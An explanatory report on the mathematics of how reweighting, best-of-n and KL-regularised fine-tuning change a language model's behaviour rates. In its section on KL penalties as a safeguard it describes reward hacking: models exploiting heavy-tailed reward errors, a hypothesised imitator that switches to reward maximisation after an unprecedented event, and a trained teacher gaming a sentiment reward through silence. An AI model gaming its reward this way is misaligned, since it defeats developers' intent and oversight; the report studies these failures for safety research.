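# Limits of reweighting and KL-regularised fine-tuning for shifting a language model's output distribution

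## Output distributions, behaviour rates and the methods that change them

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or work through mathematics problems. Much of this fine-tuning amounts to reweighting, which raises the probability of some responses the model can already produce and lowers the probability of others. A widely used version rewards the model for good responses and penalises it for drifting from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

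A developer who trains a model in this way needs to know how far the training can change the rate of a behaviour, and when a low starting rate prevents that change. The developer also needs a way to tell whether a rare behaviour remains after training, or a new one has appeared, when a test of a few hundred responses shows nothing. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observes during development are likely to occur once the public uses a model at scale. Catching them requires a held-out check, which is a measurement using prompts and graders that played no part in the training or in the choice of model.

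Throughout this report, the base model is the model before the training being discussed. It may already have been fine-tuned in an earlier round.

### From token probabilities to a behaviour rate

A model writes a response one token at a time. It draws a first token according to its probabilities given the prompt, appends that token to the text, computes new probabilities, and draws again. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

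π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Here π is the model and T is the number of tokens. The model's output distribution for a prompt gives the probability of each possible response, and these probabilities sum to one.

As a toy example, suppose a visitor asks a museum's assistant "When do you open?", each word is one token, and only four responses exist: "At nine", "At ten", "Not sure" and "Not today". The model starts with "At" 99% of the time and with "Not" 1% of the time. After "At", it continues with "nine" two times in three and with "ten" one time in three. After "Not", it always continues with "sure". Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.66 for "At nine", 0.33 for "At ten", 0.01 for "Not sure" and exactly 0 for "Not today".

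In a real model these products shrink quickly. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Almost any long text is improbable, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all the texts that share some property. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, labels each response as showing the behaviour or not. The behaviour's rate on one prompt is the total probability of the responses that show it. If the behaviour is "names no opening hour", both "Not sure" and "Not today" count, and the rate is 0.01 + 0 = 0.01. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this per-prompt quantity the elicitation probability.

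The behaviour rate is the average, over a stated set of prompts, of the probability that a response shows the behaviour. If one prompt has a probability of 0.01 and another has 0.03, the rate over the two is 0.02. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, and it doesn't show how the behaviour is spread across them. A set of 1,000 prompts that each have a probability of 0.001 has the same average as a set of 1,000 in which one prompt always produces the behaviour and the rest never do. If each prompt gets one response, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63% for the first set and 100% for the second. For this reason, Jones and colleagues also track the highest elicitation probability among the prompts, the share of prompts above a threshold, and the chance that at least one response in a batch shows the behaviour.

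The randomness can come entirely from the prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies models that always output their most probable next token, so a given prompt either produces the target token or does not. The probability of the target token is then the chance that a prompt drawn from the input distribution produces it.

### Support, and what sampling can find

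The support of a model, for a given prompt, is the set of responses with a probability above zero. In the toy model, it contains three responses and excludes "Not today". Real models rarely have such a clear boundary, because the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, unless a sampling rule removes the unlikely ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that exact support is usually too broad to be useful for analysis, because it includes a great many continuations that nobody will ever see.

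They work instead with effective support, which they define by a threshold on how often the model reaches a given partial text and then chooses a given next token. A simpler version for whole responses is enough here, in which effective support is the set of responses probable enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Whether a response is in the set depends on that number. "Not sure" has just under a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 10 samples and about a 63% chance in 100. If the toy model had given "Not today" a probability of one in a trillion instead of zero, the distribution would be mathematically different, but a thousand samples would almost certainly look the same.

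The same arithmetic underlies pass@k, a measure that researchers use mostly for mathematics and programming tasks. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt with success probability p and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the expected number of samples until the first success is 1/p, which comes to 100 for "Not sure". Best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score, succeeds at exactly the rate pass@N when the score is a plain right or wrong, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, note.

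Pass@k over several prompts is the average of the pass@k values for each prompt. Putting the average p into the formula can give a different number. Two prompts with success probabilities of 0.01 each have an average pass@100 of about 0.63. Two prompts with probabilities of 0 and 0.02 have the same average p, but their average pass@100 is about 0.43, because the first prompt fails however many attempts the model makes.

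### Comparing two distributions

Suppose the museum wants its assistant to admit uncertainty more often, with "Not sure" making up a tenth of the responses and the relative frequencies of "nine" and "ten" unchanged. The density ratio of a response is its probability under this target distribution divided by its probability under the base model.

| Response | Base model | Target | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
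| At nine | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| At ten | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Not sure | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Not today | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

Overlap means that density ratios stay below some moderate bound. Here they stay below a bound of 10, but no finite bound would hold if the target gave "Not today" any probability.

Many papers use the word "coverage" for this idea, but they do not all measure the same thing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages 1/p over prompts, where p is the base model's total probability of an optimal response. A smaller average means better coverage. If "Not sure" were the only optimal response, the average would be 100. Chen and colleagues measure the share of the target's responses whose density ratio is at least N. In the table, that share is 0.10 for N = 5 and zero for N = 20.

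KL divergence condenses the same ratios into one average. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all responses. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the museum's target, KL(target‖base) is about 0.144 nats. An average can hide its tail, and nothing in the figure 0.144 reveals that a tenth of the target's responses need a tenfold increase.

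KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(base‖target) is about 0.071 nats, half of KL(target‖base), and the gap becomes extreme when one model gives a response zero probability. If a trained model drops "Not sure" entirely and otherwise keeps its proportions, KL(trained‖base) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(base‖trained) is infinite because "Not sure" still has positive probability under the base model. Suppose instead that the trained model keeps "Not sure" at 0.01, gives 0.09 to "Not today" and splits the remaining 0.90 among the opening hours in their old proportions. KL(trained‖base) is then infinite, because "Not today" has zero probability under the base model, and KL(base‖trained) is about 0.094 nats. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes KL(base‖trained) as penalising a model for assigning "too little probability" where the base model has support, and KL(trained‖base)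 as discouraging text that is unlikely under the base.

Papers often call the two directions of KL divergence "forward" and "reverse", but they use the labels inconsistently. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses "reverse" for KL(trained‖base), while *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), uses "forward" for an expression with its arguments in the same order. Writing out the arguments avoids the ambiguity.

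### Methods, and where their training examples come from

**Weighting or filtering samples.** The most direct way to change a rate is to leave the model unchanged and weight or filter its samples. Every response still comes from the base model. Reweighting in the strict sense multiplies each response's probability by a non-negative weight and rescales the results to sum to one. A weight of 11 on "Not sure" and 1 on everything else turns the base model above into the museum's target. When each weight is the exponential of a score, this is called exponential tilting, and the same target needs a score of about 2.4 for "Not sure" and zero for the rest. Filtering reaches the target by keeping every "Not sure" and a random one in eleven of the other responses, and discarding the rest. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives the example of a dialogue system that must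 never curse, where responses with a curse get weight zero and all others keep their relative probabilities.

**Weighting training examples.** In this method, the developer trains the model to make a collection of texts more probable, with some texts counting more than others. In the version that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes, a text's weight is proportional to its frequency in the dataset times its reward, and texts with a negative reward are left out. Another version, importance-weighted fine-tuning, weights each text by a density ratio, which is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. These ratios can become very large or very small, so *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) clips them, with settings of 0.2 and 1.8, when it runs the method as a baseline. The texts may come from the model or from elsewhere,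 though the mathematics can depend on assumptions about this. For example, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives its link between weighted training and reward by assuming that the reference model gives nonzero probability to every text the trained model can produce.

**Supervised fine-tuning on supplied text.** Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weights every example equally, and a human expert or a stronger model has usually written the responses. Training minimises the average negative log probability of those responses, which, as Zeng and colleagues show, has the same solution as minimising KL(expert‖model). The order of the arguments matters a lot. Each example contributes −ln π(y | x), so in the toy model a demonstration of "At nine" contributes about 0.4 nats and a demonstration of "Not sure" about 4.6. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains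 that this penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a text in the data approaches zero. Training therefore pushes hardest on the texts to which the model gives the lowest probability. The model never has to produce these texts itself, because a person, such as a museum employee, can type "Not today" into the dataset.

**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop of sampling responses from the model, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from a second model fitted to human judgements, called a reward model, or from a program that checks the answer. A sparse reward is given only for complete success, while a dense reward also credits partial progress. For example, when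 Clay and colleagues train a model to produce a particular film quotation, their sparse reward requires the exact string, and their dense reward depends on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the response into the quotation.

Reward alone would be a poor objective. Korbak observes that the best possible model under it puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. KL-regularised training therefore maximises

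average reward − β × KL(trained‖base)

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The model that maximises this expression exactly is an exponential tilting of the base model, with the reward divided by β as the score. Notation varies: Huang and colleagues write 1/η in place of β, and Clay and colleagues divide the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty.

The examples in this loop come from the current model, which changes during training, while best-of-N always samples from the base model. The two models are identical at the start of training, when a batch of eight responses from the toy model contains no "Not sure" about 92% of the time. If only that response earns a reward, such a batch contains nothing to reinforce.

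Zhao and colleagues organise the field by where the training text comes from. They call training on samples from the current model on-policy, and training on anything else off-policy. Their off-policy group is too broad for determining what a model can learn to say, because it combines text from other sources with samples saved from an earlier version of the same model. The saved samples can only contain what that earlier version was able to produce, whereas text from other sources may contain responses that the base model would not sample in a billion attempts.

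Methods with the same name can use different kinds of text. Korbak lists both hand-curated datasets and filtered model outputs as sources for SFT. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) runs SFT on the model's own outputs. It samples eight responses per question, keeps the correct ones within a length limit, trains on those, and samples again from the updated model. Developers also run the methods in sequence, often with SFT on supplied text before reinforcement learning. If a behaviour becomes more common over the whole sequence, one has to examine the model between stages to know whether reinforcement learning found the behaviour or only amplified what the model had learned from the supplied text.

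## What exact reweighting can reach and what it costs in KL divergence

For any bounded reward and any positive β, the exponentially tilted distribution is the only optimum of the KL-regularised objective. It shows how far the objective can move a behaviour's rate when training works perfectly, though training a real model only approximates it.

### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

Take a single prompt, and let π₀(y) be the base model's probability for response y and r(y) its reward. Multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale:

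π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β ln Z

Now let π be any candidate for the trained model. Substituting this expression for the reward into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel:

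average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every candidate. The remaining KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used this result to reinterpret the fine-tuning of language models. In their reading, the base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof and traces the mathematics to earlier research that treats control as an inference problem.

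In the museum assistant example, suppose "Not sure" has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and β is 0.417. The weight on "Not sure" is then exp(1/0.417), or about 11, and the optimum is the target from before, with "Not sure" at 10%. The objective is about 0.040 for this distribution and 0.01 for the unchanged base model. A model that always answers "Not sure" gets the full reward, but its KL divergence from the base model is 4.6 nats, which brings the objective down to −0.92.

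Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and training may stop far from it. A failure to reach a given rate can therefore come from the target or from the approximation, and only the first can be seen from the formula for π*.

### What reweighting cannot add or remove

The factor exp(r(y)/β)/Z is positive and finite whenever the rewards are finite, so the optimum has the same support as the base model, meaning that it gives positive probability to the same responses. In the museum example, "Not today" has probability zero under the base model, so giving it a reward of a million would not change the optimum.

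A finite reward also cannot remove a response completely. With β at 0.1, a reward of −1 for "Not sure" cuts its rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2.2 million. Reducing the rate to zero takes a reward of minus infinity, which is equivalent to the zero weight on curses in Korbak's example.

Even a model far from the optimum cannot produce a response that has zero probability under the base model if its KL(trained‖base) is finite, because adding such a response makes the divergence infinite. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) count this in favour of KL penalties, since a bad outcome that is impossible under the base model stays impossible as long as the divergence is finite.

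That protection covers very little in language models, because they rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero. The softmax function turns the network's scores into token probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and rescaling the results, so even a token that scores 20 below the top token gets about two billionths of the top token's probability. Exact zeros appear only when a value is too small for the computer's number format or when a developer deliberately blocks a token.

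Truncated decoding deliberately sets the probability of less likely tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.95, the museum assistant always starts with "At", which alone has a probability of 99%, so it can never answer "Not sure".

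Truncation works token by token, so it can also remove behaviours that are fairly common in total. Suppose 1,000 different opening words each have a probability of 0.00005, and all of them lead to the same kind of answer. Together they account for 5% of responses, and top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every one. A developer who samples training responses this way can't directly reinforce that behaviour. The underlying model still gives it positive probability, so it may reappear when someone samples without truncation.

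### How far a reward moves a behaviour's rate

Suppose every response that shows a behaviour earns R more than every response that doesn't, and that rewards are equal within each group. The factor Z is common to both groups and cancels when one divides their probabilities. What remains is a rule about odds, meaning the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(R/β)

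Only the ratio R/β matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. For the same reason, a β from one project means little in another unless the rewards have the same scale. With R = 1, the optimum gives these rates:

| Rate under the base model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
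| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 45,000 | 33% |

At β = 0.1 the multiplier on the odds is about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-thousand behaviour to about 96% of responses and a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 2%. A low starting rate doesn't prevent the shift in principle, but each thousandfold drop in that rate adds about 6.9 to the R/β needed to reach a given final rate. A developer could solve the equation for any target rate between zero and one, and later experiments test how well such steering works.

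Real rewards vary within each group, so the multiplier is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses with the behaviour, divided by the same average over its responses without it. The multiplier is at most exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. A reward that only loosely tracks the behaviour may produce a much smaller multiplier.

The possible gain in the objective is also smaller when the behaviour starts out rare. The objective's value at the optimum is β ln Z. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.31 for the one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 0.002 for the one-in-a-million behaviour. If training never finds the rarer behaviour, the model's score is therefore only 0.002 below the optimum. Whether training finds it depends on the number of samples, which the formula doesn't include.

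### The KL cost of a shift

The odds rule starts from a reward and a penalty. We can also ask what minimum KL divergence is needed to move a behaviour's rate from p to q on one prompt, whatever the method or reward.

Divide the responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. KL(trained‖base) then splits exactly into a part for the change in the two totals, and a part for changes in relative frequencies within each group. The second part is a weighted average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

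KL(trained‖base) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The two sides are equal when the responses within each group keep their relative frequencies. Tilting with a single reward gap has this property, so it reaches a given rate at the lowest possible cost. The museum's target, for example, costs 0.144 nats, and no other model with "Not sure" at 10% is closer to the base model. The minimum costs for some larger shifts, in nats, are:

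| Starting rate | To 1% | To 50% | To certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.151 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

Large shifts require a large KL divergence. Raising a behaviour from one in a million responses to half of all responses on a given prompt takes at least 6.2 nats, so a measured divergence of 1 nat on that prompt would rule out such a shift.

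The same bound is much less reassuring for small rates. A divergence of only 0.01 nats is compatible with a rise from one in a million to about 1 in 640, a more than 1,500-fold increase. The divergence required is roughly the new rate multiplied by the logarithm of the increase, so even a very large relative increase requires little divergence if the new rate is still low. A rate of 1 in 640 may be tolerable for a behaviour that merely annoys users but not for one that could do serious damage, and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats would not reveal the increase.

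Developers usually report KL divergence as an average over many prompts, which can also hide large changes on a few of them. Suppose training raises the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 1 on one prompt in 10,000, and changes nothing on the other prompts. The KL divergence on the affected prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is about 0.0014 nats.

The result depends on whether the developer penalises KL divergence or caps its average. With a fixed penalty coefficient β, the trade-off between reward and KL is separate for each prompt. The penalty for certainty on the affected prompt is 13.8 × β, which at β = 0.1 exceeds a reward of 1, so the optimal probability is only 2.2%, however many other prompts there are. A cap on the average allows a large divergence on a few prompts. An average of 0.01 nats would allow certainty on about 7 such prompts in every 10,000.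 Some developers also adjust β during training to hold the average KL near a target, which makes the penalty act more like a cap.

### Limits on the density ratio

A bound on KL divergence limits only the average log density ratio under the trained model, so the ratio for a response can be very large as long as the trained model rarely produces that response. Limiting the ratio itself prevents this, because if no response can become more than 10 times as likely, no behaviour can either.

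Best-of-n sampling also limits the density ratio, to at most n. It can only return a response that the base model drew at least once in n attempts, and the chance of drawing that response is at most n times its base probability. The same limit follows from an exact formula that *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives for rewards without ties. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ. Because F(y) and G(y) lie between zero and one, this is at most n(F(y) − G(y)), and F(y) − G(y) is the base probability of y.

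Beirami and colleagues prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, although many papers state it as the exact value. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs with different rewards. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when repeated draws of the same response are very unlikely, which holds if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. Long responses often satisfy this, but short ones may not. If the museum rewards "Not sure", draws 10 responses and breaks ties at random, the true divergence is about 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 1.40.

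For n = 1,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.9 nats on the divergence. With a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, some model could produce a one-in-a-million behaviour about 48% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 can't raise its probability above 1 in 1,000. Two methods with the same reported KL can therefore differ greatly in their worst case for a rare behaviour.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed around the ratio limit. It ranks the possible actions by a score and then picks at random, according to the base distribution, from the top fraction f. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates this definition and proves that no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. If every action has a hidden, non-negative cost, the expected cost can grow by at most the same factor, even if the developer doesn't know what the cost is.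 *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% and has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any strategy with this guarantee.

Carey works out when the guarantee fails. He splits true performance into a score the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. The guarantee needs an upper limit on the implicit part. Without one, an action the quantilizer does not select might have been very good for reasons the score does not measure. If the implicit part has only a lower limit, either pure imitation of the base distribution or pure optimisation of the score has the better guarantee. If it has no limits, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

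His experiments gave quantilization mixed support. He trained agents on three simulated tasks, a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using scores that could reward the wrong behaviour. The quantilizers had better true performance than the full optimisers on all three. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with f at 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These quantilizers were approximations learned from recorded demonstrations, with five training runs for each setting, so the experiments test the idea more than the theorem.

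Repetition weakens the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges in its announcement. A limit of 10 on the ratio for each of three successive decisions allows a ratio of 1,000 for the three together. The same compounding occurs in a language model if the limit applies to each token rather than to the whole response. A ratio of at most 2 per token permits a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens, which is no limit in practice.

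A chi-squared penalty is a softer way to discourage large ratios. The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under the trained model, minus one, so it uses the ratio itself where KL divergence uses its logarithm. Moving a rate from p to q requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)). Going from one in a million to one half requires about 250,000, against 6.2 for KL divergence. The weights at the optimum rise linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. With R = 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, a one-in-a-thousand behaviour reaches only 0.6%, and a one-in-a-million behaviour 6 in a million. The chi-squared penalty therefore multiplies the rates of rare behaviours by about the same factor whatever their starting rate, whereas exponential tilting can multiply them by thousands. The coefficients of the two penalties have different units, so this comparison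 is little help in judging which is stricter at a given setting.

Even under this penalty, a probability can rise from one in a million to about 1 in 10,000 with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01. Unlike exponential tilting, the penalty can also remove responses entirely, because the linear weights are zero for responses with low enough rewards.

### KL penalties as a safeguard

The reward in training is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. A common argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the model close to text on which the reward is roughly right. Two theoretical papers argue that the penalty can fail to do this, one because of how errors in the reward are distributed, the other because of which outputs the base model assigns some probability to.

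In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat reward as true usefulness plus an error. They find that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a model can reach any average reward while keeping its KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

The construction works because making a very rare output slightly less rare adds little KL divergence. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that to 1% adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A reward above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that to 1 in 100,000 also adds more than 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. At still higher thresholds, the KL divergence keeps falling towards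 zero while the gain stays the same. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the model doesn't become more useful, because it behaves like the base model nearly all the time and exploits an error the rest of the time.

The derivation of the optimum also fails for heavy-tailed rewards. Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum.

If the tails are light, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in average reward, and that gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty enough can make the trained model arbitrarily useful. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls when a model is trained too far on a learned reward. Dependence between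 error and usefulness could explain this even without heavy tails.

Their own measurements gave little sign of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama 7B chat model with the larger of the two. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high reward, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better ones may exist.

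A developer can avoid this failure by bounding the reward, as many tasks with a right-or-wrong score already do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average reward by at most about 0.07. Kwa and colleagues accept this remedy but warn that it can distort the goal when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with trading profits. Bounding the reward also doesn't bound the harm, because a divergence of 0.01 nats can still raise the probability of a disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 640 if the disaster comes with a small reward.

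Cohen and colleagues question the use of the base model as the reference. A developer may want a model to stay close to a trusted source, such as careful human demonstrators, but can only measure its distance from a base model that imitates them. A small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small one from the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because its training data can't rule it out, and the trained model copies the imitator. Then KL(trained‖imitator) is zero and KL(demonstrators‖imitator) is tiny, but KL(trained‖demonstrators) is infinite.

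Their main theorem shows that this problem is worse for an ideal imitator that considers every computable pattern and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising the reward. No past data can distinguish the two, and the second needs only a little extra code, so the imitator must give it non-negligible weight. Once the event occurs, a trained model can adopt the second program's behaviour. The KL divergence this requires depends on the length of the extra code and doesn't grow with how long the model keeps maximising. More training data reduces the problem only slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

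For the argument to be a warning about real systems, near-maximal reward must also be dangerous, the agent must be able to find the strategies that achieve it, and real networks must resemble the ideal imitator in the relevant respect. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the last premise with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a text conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited the total KL divergence for each 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and staying silent added little KL divergence once the silence was established. With 10 nats, the teacher used most of its KL budget moving toward silence but got there only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's transcripts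 better than those of the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain when the base model shows it once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the trained model had moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. This inference rests on a judgement about the training data, not a measurement. They did seven training runs and discarded one because it earned little reward. The experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal strategies tend to be simple.

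The silent teacher also illustrates why the total divergence of an episode matters more than the average per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell, yet empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The trained model used divergence once to switch to the new pattern, and a longer conversation had more turns after the switch.

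Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two models give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. As a remedy, they propose a more cautious base model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. Staying close to this cautious model guarantees staying at least as close to the demonstrators, provided the true demonstrator is among the plausible models. They concede that nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this model for a large language model.

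Both papers show that a small KL divergence permits bad outcomes, but they don't show that KL penalties usually fail, because training may not reach those outcomes. A limit on density ratios would block the construction by Kwa and colleagues, which multiplies the probability of extreme rewards by ever larger factors. It would do less against Cohen and colleagues' objection, because a limit measured relative to a poor imitator still allows the imitator's mistakes.

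### What training code optimises in practice

All of these results assume that training optimises the stated objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that adding an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with training without one and stopping at the same KL divergence. The penalty can raise measured reward at a given divergence, but true reward does not rise with it. Standard training algorithms also limit each update, so some regularisation remains even when β is zero.

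The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Computing KL(trained‖base) exactly would require summing over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates, K1 and K3. Both use ρ, the base model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's. K1 is −ln ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ. Both give the right divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

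An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model. Changing the model changes both the value of the estimate on a given sample and the chance of drawing that sample. Adding the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, captures the first effect, and subtracting it from the reward captures the second. Shah and colleagues show that, of the four combinations of estimator and placement, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and only when the samples come from the current model. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model.

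They also trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Training was unstable with K1 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. It was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but configurations with correct gradients produced models that did better on both similar problems and different tasks.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, uses K3 in the loss. For a one-token response, the gradient that Shah and colleagues derive is exactly that of KL(base‖trained), the intended divergence with its arguments reversed. This reversed divergence only slightly penalises adding responses that the base model almost never gives. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum raises a behaviour from one in a million to about 90%, whereas the intended penalty would raise it to only 2.2%. Longer responses don't follow this calculation exactly,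 because the gradient in the loss ignores how each token changes the text that follows.

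## How many samples a shift requires

The formula for the optimal distribution uses the base model's probability for every possible response. Nobody can list all of those probabilities, so in practice a developer works from a sample of the model's responses. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million. In theory, a large enough reward can raise it to half of all responses. But a developer who draws 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of getting no example of the behaviour to reward.

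### Weighting a finite sample

The most direct way to approximate the tilted distribution is to draw N responses from the base model, give each a weight of exp(r/β), and divide each weight by the total:

Wᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / [ exp(r(y₁)/β) + … + exp(r(y_N)/β) ]

These are self-normalised importance weights, in which the sum over the sample replaces Z. To estimate how often a behaviour occurs under the target, the developer adds up the weights of the sampled responses that show it.

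In the museum example, "Not sure" has a weight of 11 and every other response has a weight of 1. A sample of 100 responses contains one "Not sure" on average. If it contains exactly one, the estimated rate is 11/(11 + 99), or 10%, which is correct. If it contains two, the estimate is 18%. If it contains none, which happens 37% of the time, the estimate is zero whatever the weights.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

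ESS = 1 / (W₁² + … + W_N²)

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single response has nearly all the weight. For 100 museum responses with one "Not sure", it is 55. In large samples it approaches N/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the base model. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of 1 + χ².

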